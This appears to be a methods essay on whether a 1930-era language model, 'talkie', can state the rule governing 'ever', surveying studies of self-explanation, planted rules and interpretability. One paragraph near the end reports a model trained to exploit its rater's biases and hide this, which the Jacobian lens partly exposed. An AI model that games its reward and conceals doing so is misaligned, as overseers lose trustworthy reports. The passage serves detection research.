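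Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the readers' gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, the largest drop among the five families. The model's own explanation always helped more, which they take as evidence of some self-knowledge, but explanations from other families still provided most of the benefit.

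Some explanations can be bad even when the average is good. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the vehicle go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were exchanged.

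The same replacement is possible for "ever". One group of readers gets talkie's explanation, another gets one from a control reader or from talkie's modern twin, and both try to predict talkie's verdicts. Where talkie agrees with English, any correct explanation of "ever" will predict its verdicts. The comparison therefore depends on sentences where talkie departs from English, like those in the fourth and fifth rows of the example. If talkie has no such departures, this test can't show whether the explanation is talkie's own, and the experimenter has to rely on the controls described earlier.

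### An explanation that works only on models

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested explanations on models instead of people. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Each training prompt ended by using the new word to request a kind of answer, and the training answers all shared a property, such as being a single sentence. They then asked Gemma what the word meant. In a test they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the request with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

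Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. The researchers at first took this for a failure, according to a blog post on the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a request for a tiramisu recipe got little more than a list of ingredients. The word also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

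A human reader could not learn from "lack" to give short answers, so it is not an explicit statement. But a human grader who marked it plainly wrong would have missed that Gemma had connected the new word with brevity. A good plug-in result is evidence that the text affects a model in the right way, but only the test with readers can show that the text explains anything.

Averaged over seven concepts, longer explanations produced 83% of the change seen in the training examples, compared with 92% for the trained word itself and 25% for Gemma's most common synonym. But Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote these explanations by condensing Gemma's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire. One of the trained words made Gemma use "like" more often, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's explanation of this habit came from the many "likes" in the answers rather than from a description Gemma gave. Anyone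 who tidies up talkie's answers before grading could add information in the same way.

A plug-in score can also be too high. The explanation of a word for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning the resulting answers were worse than the training examples. Its instructions included using random words and making spelling mistakes.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found another kind of unhelpful explanation. They taught Mistral 7B a word for answers suited to schoolchildren, and the model sometimes described such answers with words it had made up, including "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the trained word.

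A plug-in test for "ever" could put talkie's explanation into a prompt about a coined word, "wesk", and measure whether talkie's probabilities for "wesk" move toward its pattern for "ever". The explanation mustn't mention "ever" or a synonym, because "*wesk* is used like *ever*" would pass the test perfectly without explaining anything. It is also unclear whether the method suits a rule of grammar. According to the blog post, nobody has worked out when models can describe what they have learned, and they may do it less well when the task depends less on particular words.

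### Models that follow a rule but can't state it

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether models that follow a rule can also state it. Their 29 kinds of rule were simple, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and applied to strings of about five words. Each model saw labelled examples, classified new strings, and then had to state the rule. Some strings had changes, such as "parisian" in place of "paris", meant to expose a rule that was only nearly right. The table gives averages over the three kinds of rule that each model followed best.

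| Model | Ordinary strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99.0% | 89.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 93.1% | 71.9% |

Since the examples were in the prompt, stating the rule here counts as inference from them. A second experiment came a little closer to elicitation, though each prompt still contained 32 examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten kinds of rule until it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. The model then stated the rule correctly in none of 200 cases. After further training on explanations of the other rules, its accuracy at stating the rule was still 0% for seven of the ten kinds.

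Sherburn and colleagues were willing to accept an unexpected rule if it fitted the model's labels, which is the right policy for judging whether an explanation describes the model. They read hundreds of answers by hand and found no such rule. They also caution that the model might give a correct statement only because it is the most likely continuation of the text, in which case it would not be evidence that the model had examined its own reasoning.

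Most of this work was finished by June 2023, and later models do better. Hewitt and colleagues got a model with 4 billion parameters to describe a behaviour after seeing only examples of it. They also cite a study in which models trained to make risky bets became more likely to describe themselves as "risky". Mayne and colleagues report positive results from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which used both people and models as readers. The record is still mixed, because *Would this change your answer?* found that explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes did not help readers unless the model had special training.

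Talkie may have more in common with Curie and GPT-3 than with the newer models. It has the same number of parameters as Curie, and its base version has had no instruction tuning.

### Stating a rule and then predicting with it

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) describes a test in which models had to use rules they had written themselves. A model first reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in an unfamiliar world and writes down that world's laws. It then rewrites the laws as precise rules, predicts what will happen in new situations, and finally reviews its own work. Each stage takes place in a fresh session that receives only the finished text of earlier stages, not the reasoning behind it.

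In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages. In the first two worlds, it also needed a compact, well-organised set of rules. Each model made five attempts per world.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
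|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Five attempts are too few to rank the models. The results at each stage are more informative, because they show that a model can state a rule correctly and fail to predict with it, or predict correctly without being able to state the rule. In Decay World, three attempts passed both rule-writing stages and then failed at prediction. Across all 15 attempts, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size, mostly because the model had gone back to ordinary physics.

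The opposite happened with F = mv. Gemini wrote ordinary physics in four of its five attempts, but its predictions passed in three of those four. Either the written rules contained more of the right law than the judges recognized, or the model corrected the rules while predicting. A fresh session removes the model's memory of its earlier reasoning but not its general knowledge, which is the reason for testing explanations of "ever" on readers who know no English.

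A model's judgment of whether its own explanation is right is unreliable. Among attempts with an error in the first three stages, the model's review wrongly reported none in 5 of 6 cases for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle's mechanics and 10 of 15 for Decay World.

### Graders who already know the answer

Testing every answer on human readers would be slow, so an experimenter with thousands of answers will want graders to sort them first. Those graders will probably know the rule, which can distort their judgment.

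Zhang used Claude and GPT as judges, and had a person settle the cases where they disagreed. The person sided with GPT in 14 of 17 disputed cases on Aristotle's mechanics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 on F = mv. A judge's good record on one subject therefore didn't predict a good record on the other.

In Decay World the judges also had to check answers for a list of banned words, such as "energy" and "friction". GPT sometimes reported a banned word that the answer didn't contain, or objected to a word that wasn't on the list. Of its 18 disputed verdicts, 16 involved an error of this kind. Six of the 18 matched the human audit, so at least four verdicts were right despite such an error. Checking only whether a judge's verdicts are correct would miss these errors in its reasons.

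GPT had apparently reacted to ideas associated with the banned words. A grader makes a similar error in hindsight by seeing a suitable word and supplying the idea. An invented example is the answer "*Ever* is used where the sense is general." A linguist may read "general" as meaning that a claim about a class carries over to its parts. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't use the answer to choose between "Every man who ever bought it died in it" and "Every man who bought it ever died in it".

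Model judges may also favour familiar phrases. "*Ever* occurs in negative and other non-affirmative contexts" resembles a modern textbook, but "*Ever* requires a term which the logicians call distributed" is closer to the general rule. A judge that looks for modern vocabulary could easily mark the second answer wrong. The same concern applies to the modern model that judged GPT-1900's physics answers. Claude is an especially poor judge for tuned talkie, because training has already pushed talkie toward answers that Claude prefers.

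A rubric written before anyone sees the answers helps with both problems, particularly if it includes examples of near misses. These are invented:

| Answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "*Ever* belongs to negatives and questions." | School version | It excludes "every man who ever". |
| "*Ever* is used where the sense is general." | Fail | A reader can't apply it to new sentences. |
| "What we affirm of a class is true of its parts." | Fail | It has no connection with "ever". |
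| "*Ever* requires a term which the logicians call distributed." | Pass | It states the connection in period terms. |
| "*Ever* follows *no* and *every*." | Fail, but keep | It may describe the model accurately. |

Readers should still get the fourth answer. They can't apply a term they don't know, so the answer should come with a definition of "distributed" taken from an old logic book rather than written by the grader.

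To keep the graders blind, the experimenter mixes talkie's answers with those of control readers and the modern twin, and removes anything that identifies the source. The style of an answer may still reveal that it is talkie's, so the experimenter can check whether the blinding worked by asking the graders afterwards to guess where each answer came from.

The mixture should also contain planted answers whose correct marks the experimenter knows. Some can be true statements of the rule in old prose. Others can be vague remarks from real grammars about other words, with "ever" substituted, and a grader who finds the rule in those is reading it in. If graders pass a share h of the true statements and a share f of the false ones, and pass a share g of talkie's answers, the estimated share that is really correct is

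p = (g − f) / (h − f)

With h = 90%, f = 5% and g = 14%, p is about 11%. If the graders had passed only 5% of talkie's answers, the estimate would be zero.

This correction matters most when correct answers are rare. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade explanations, after finding that it agreed with human marks on about 95% of 78 test cases. That was accurate enough to detect a large improvement. But if two of talkie's 100 answers state the rule and a grader wrongly passes 5% of the rest, about five of the seven answers that pass will be wrong.

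Two graders should mark every answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Zhang's human audit covered only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so it couldn't catch errors that both made. Graders who have learned modern linguistics are likely to have the same hindsight. Someone should therefore also check a random sample of the answers the two graders agreed on by giving it to readers who don't know the rule.

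## Testing the method on known cases and reading a failure

Suppose talkie-1930 goes through the whole procedure and never states the rule for "ever". How much this failure means depends on how often the procedure fails with models that know the rule. A success could also mislead, because the prompts and graders might produce one with a model that never learned the rule. Experiments on "ever" can't measure either error rate, because nobody knows in advance what talkie can state. Developers of a medical test try it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain, and an experimenter can similarly try the procedure on models with planted rules.

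### Planting a rule

The base version of talkie is public, so an experimenter can make copies and train each one a little further. To make the training text, a program could insert "wesk", the coined word from the control experiments, into several thousand ordinary sentences from old books. For half of the copies, the program would place the word according to a rule that no sentence mentions. For the other half, it would insert the word just as often but at random, so these copies would have the same exposure to "wesk" but no placement rule to learn.

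The experimenter then has to use minimal pairs to confirm that the training worked. A copy that can't tell right placements from wrong ones hasn't learned the rule, so its failure to state the rule shouldn't count as a miss for the method. A second person replaces the copies' names with code numbers and runs the same prompts on all of them with the same settings. Graders who don't know which number belongs to which copy mark the answers. The method "reports the rule" for a copy if at least 10 of its 100 answers are correct.

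The table gives invented results for four strengths of hint.

| Strongest hint in the prompt | Hits, of 20 copies that learned the rule | False alarms, of 20 copies trained on random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations of unrelated rules | 3 | 0 |
| One pair of sentences | 12 | 1 |
| The idea on which the rule depends | 17 | 9 |
| Most of the rule itself | 20 | 19 |

With one pair of sentences, the hit rate h is 60% and the false-alarm rate f is 5%. If p is the chance, before the test, that a model has the rule, then a success changes that chance to

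P(rule | success) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

and a failure changes it to

P(rule | failure) = (1 − h)p / ((1 − h)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

When p = 50%, a success raises the chance to 92%, but a failure lowers it only to 30%. With the stronger hint in the next row, a success raises it to 65% and a failure lowers it to 21%. A stronger hint therefore makes a success weaker evidence and a failure stronger evidence, which is a reason to run the whole series even after the result seems clear.

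For "ever", good scores on the minimal pairs would already put p well above 50%. The false-alarm rate is still useful because it estimates how often these prompts and graders would yield a correct statement from a model that never learned the pattern.

Forty copies is a small sample. If one copy in 20 gives a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 25%. Sampling more answers from each copy doesn't help much, because all of a copy's answers share the same training. It is also better to plant several different rules, because a single rule given to all 20 copies might happen to be easy to state.

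### Models that stated what their examples implied

Researchers have already run trials of this kind on modern models. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that together implied a fact, though no single example stated it. They then asked for the fact with none of the examples in the prompt and no room for written reasoning. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the five tasks:

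| Task | Training examples | What the model could state |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 km away | The right city, 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | The bias, but with low accuracy |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | Correct Python definitions of most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | The right pair from a list, seldom but more often than the baseline |
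| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The hidden values, with 80% probability on average |

Few models stated the coin's bias correctly, but those trained on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gave that answer a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases. The models had to combine many examples to learn this, because telling an 80% coin from a 70% coin takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence.

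A model asked to define an unknown function may write "x + 14" by chance, so they also estimated the false-alarm rate by measuring how often the model gave that definition when asked about the wrong function names. Using the original model would have set the baseline too low, because models without the training often refused to answer. Talkie's baseline could also be too low if the control copies had never been trained on text containing "wesk" and produced nonsense whenever it appeared.

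Treutlein and colleagues think the models more likely learned the hidden fact during training than recalled some training examples and worked out the answer on the spot. When they put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. However, they had not tried to optimise the prompts for this comparison, and in early trials GPT-4 learned from the prompt better than GPT-3.5 did.

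When a weak model fails to state a pattern, it may have learned the pattern as well as a strong model would but be less able to state it. On the coin, mixture and parity tasks, GPT-4 predicted new training-style examples no better than GPT-3.5 but was better at stating the hidden fact. On the mixture task, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but still did badly at naming the functions. Treutlein and colleagues also found that results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, especially on the harder tasks.

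Other trials had mixed results. In a similar success, the models trained on risky bets described their habit by calling themselves "risky", but the GPT-3 models that Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned never stated their rules without further training. The studies used different models, rules and prompts, so neither success rate necessarily applies to talkie.

### When the model has no word for the rule

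A fair objection to these successes is that the models already had words for everything they stated. GPT-3.5 could discuss Paris before fine-tuning, so the new training only had to connect "City 50337" with its existing concept of Paris. The model could then use everything it could already say about the city. A model trained on text up to 1930 has no ready-made concept of a downward-entailing position, so there may be nothing to connect "ever" to.

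The function task gives a partial answer. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on functions with large constants, such as x + 883, and the models did well on these too. Few texts discuss that function, so the model probably had to assemble the definition from familiar parts. Talkie would have to do something similar with "class", "part" and "hold", which it could have learned from old logic books. But adding a number is a very common operation, while texts from any period rarely discuss a link between an inference and the position of a word.

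The experimenter can measure how much this matters by planting rules that differ in how easily a writer of 1930 could name them:

- "Wesk" comes only before the name of a liquid. There is an everyday word for this.
- "Wesk" fits only where the two people or things named could change places. Logicians of the time called such relations symmetrical, but most writers would need a phrase.
- "Wesk" fits only in a statement that, once true, stays true. "Ann has seen Rome" qualifies and "Ann lives in Rome" does not. There seems to be no common word for this.

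The last rule is also like the one for "ever" in that it is easy to mistake for a shallower rule, here that "wesk" goes with "has". The training and test sentences should therefore include "The mill is older than the church", which stays true but doesn't contain "has", and "Ann has a cold", which contains "has" but doesn't stay true.

Suppose the method, using a prompt with one pair of sentences, identifies the liquid rule in 16 of 20 copies, the change-places rule in 11, and the last rule in 2 (these numbers are also invented). Then we would expect talkie's failure to explain "ever" even if it follows the general rule perfectly.

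Planted rules also differ from real ones in how the model learns them. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge using datasets full of relevant examples, whereas in ordinary training the evidence is scattered among irrelevant documents. They think the scattering could make the hidden fact harder to infer, but that the greater variety of ordinary text might help. A hit rate from planted rules is therefore only a rough guide to how well the method would work on "ever", which appeared in millions of sentences of every kind in talkie's training text.

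### Four causes of failure

When talkie doesn't state the rule, the experimenter should look for the cause before concluding anything about the concept.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the pattern. | Minimal pairs with "every man who", "before" and rarer expressions | Scores near 50% |
| It can't handle the format. | The same format with a rule that old grammars state, such as the one for "since" and "for" | It fails to explain that rule too. |
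| The prompt was poor. | Several wordings, tried on copies with planted rules | Other wordings get statements from the copies, and the one used for "ever" doesn't. |
| It can't put the pattern into words. | Planted rules of a similar kind, in a format and wording that work for easier rules | The copies follow the rules but don't state them. |

The tests work best in this order. Changing the prompt won't help if the model never learned where "ever" goes, and we can't blame the difficulty of the concept while the model also fails to explain "since" and "for". A failure may have more than one cause. If talkie can barely handle a format with an easy rule, it could fail with a harder one, and that failure would look like an inability to put the rule into words.

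To help check for the last cause, the experimenter can write a true statement of the rule and a false one of similar length and style, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. Because one sentence may be more probable just for its wording, the experimenter then repeats the comparison with "often" in place of "ever" in both statements. If the true statement leads by 7 bits with "ever" and by 2 with "often", about 5 bits of the lead depend on "ever". Such a model has connected the word with a description of its use, even if it never writes the description. This doesn't count as elicitation, because the experimenter supplied both statements, but it would suggest that the difficulty is in producing the words.

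### Task demands and small models

Format failures are likely to be common in a model like talkie. Developmental psychologists use "task demands" to mean difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand a story and still fail because the question confuses her. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones.

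They used 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick arithmetic questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given ones. For predicting words and judging grammar, they compared a direct question with a measurement of the model's probabilities. Where a test gave an accuracy, they measured the gap between the methods in log-odds:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

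Here a is the accuracy with the less demanding method and b is the accuracy with the more demanding one. In an invented example, a small model that scores 90% when measured by probability and 60% when asked directly has a gap of 1.8. A larger model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.7.

The gap tended to be smaller in larger models for all four kinds of test, though the trend was not statistically significant for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, at ten points during its training. On number patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier.

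These models are old now, but the Pythia family is a useful comparison with talkie. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 207 billion tokens, against talkie's 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. When Hu and Frank asked the Pythia models which of two sentences was more grammatical, models of every size did little better than chance, although they assigned higher probabilities to the grammatical sentences. Talkie might well do the same when asked directly about "ever", and its answer would then show nothing about what it had learned.

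Hu and Frank distinguish a demanding format from a difficult subject. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, whereas turning the sums into a story adds demands unrelated to arithmetic. The distinction is less clear in elicitation, because putting the rule into words is part of what the experimenter wants to test. Offering a list of possible rules would greatly lower the demands but also give away the answer. The experimenter can safely remove only the other demands, such as unfamiliar layouts, long instructions and modern vocabulary.

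### How much of talkie's weakness is real

Tests can also make a historical model look weaker than it is by asking about things it could not have read about. The best evidence comes from Levine and colleagues, who found that talkie's deficit against its modern twin roughly halved when they removed anachronistic questions.

Levine and colleagues suspect that badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects explain why talkie still does worse on some tests. Neither should matter much for using "ever", since talkie was close to the twin on basic language understanding, but they might matter more for explaining it. Levine and colleagues note that older transcription software struggles unless the layout is simple and the scan is clean. A novel is mostly plain paragraphs, but a school grammar has numbered rules, italics and columns of examples. Talkie may therefore have learned where "ever"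 goes from fairly clean text, but learned how people explain such rules from badly garbled text.

This is a guess, but the experimenter could test it by training a copy of talkie further on carefully transcribed grammars, leaving out those that discuss "ever" or "any". If the copy then explains other rules better and also explains "ever", the earlier failure was at least partly due to a lack of practice in writing explanations.

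### What a model can report about its own processing

A failure is hardest to interpret when the model uses the pattern and handles the format but still can't state the rule. Work on the internal states of modern models suggests how this might happen. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) examines which of a model's internal representations it can put into words, with most experiments run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

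A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer its state at that token is a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to h at a given layer would change the state in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The method, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies h by J and then applies the model's own final step. This gives a ranked list of words that this state tends, in general, to make the model produce. Only about 25 of these words are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's state.

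What the model reports depends mostly on that small part. In one experiment, researchers prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split an internal representation of the item into the part that the lens can read and the rest. When they swapped the readable part for another item's, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up about 93% of the representation, had that effect in only 5%.

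In an experiment similar to the problem of "ever", Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words from the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among those words while the model was reading the same passage, and the model answered correctly. They found the same with past tense. The model followed the grammar both times, but the name of the category became available for report only when the question required it.

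In another test, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently used different representations to write the language and to name it.

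Talkie could be in a similar position with "ever". Its probabilities may follow the general rule through processing that it can't report, and a question may not bring that information into a form it can express. The modern model had an advantage in these experiments because "adjective" and "Spanish" are single familiar words. The rule for "ever" relates several ideas, and talkie has no name for it.

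When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the words that were most active according to the lens, the model still judged whether sentences were acceptable English about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. It also did much worse at completing analogies and writing summaries. If talkie works the same way, excellent scores on minimal pairs would be weak evidence that it can form a general explanation, because judging sentences and forming an explanation would depend on different processing.

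Suppression impaired performance on mathematical problems much less when the model could write out its steps. The researchers think this is because the model then doesn't have to hold the steps internally. For "ever", this favours the prompt built from the model's own sentences, which presents the written evidence before asking for the rule. Letting the model write a few remarks on each sentence first might also help, but the experimenter would then have to decide beforehand which part of the output counts as the answer.

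Base models may form relevant ideas later than tuned models do. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens showed words such as "unsafe" in the tuned model while that model was still reading the message. At the same point in the base model, the lens showed words such as "pain". The two models gave similar replies, but the base model tended to form the relevant ideas only when it began its reply. A base talkie might likewise form no explanation of "ever" until it is partway through a sentence that needs one. That would be another reason to end the prompt with "The reason is that".

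Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens a small trial on known cases. They applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that rated its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings on ordinary prompts, and neither appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without that training. But the training had taught the model about these biases as facts, so the trial did not test an unstated rule. The lens also read the model's state directly, without the model saying anything about it.

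Nobody seems to have reported using the lens on a historical model. It should be possible with talkie, because the method needs only access to the model's internal states, and readings already exist for some open models. An experimenter could compare the readings at "ever" while talkie continues a novel and while it answers a question about the word. If "class" or "whole" appeared with the question, but not with the novel or a similar question about "often", talkie would probably have some of the relevant ideas available even if its written answer was poor. If "negative" appeared instead, the school rule might be interfering with its answer.

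An empty reading would be harder to interpret. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it lists active concepts without showing how the model combines them. The general rule for "ever" is almost entirely a matter of how its parts combine, so the lens could miss it even in a model that could state it.
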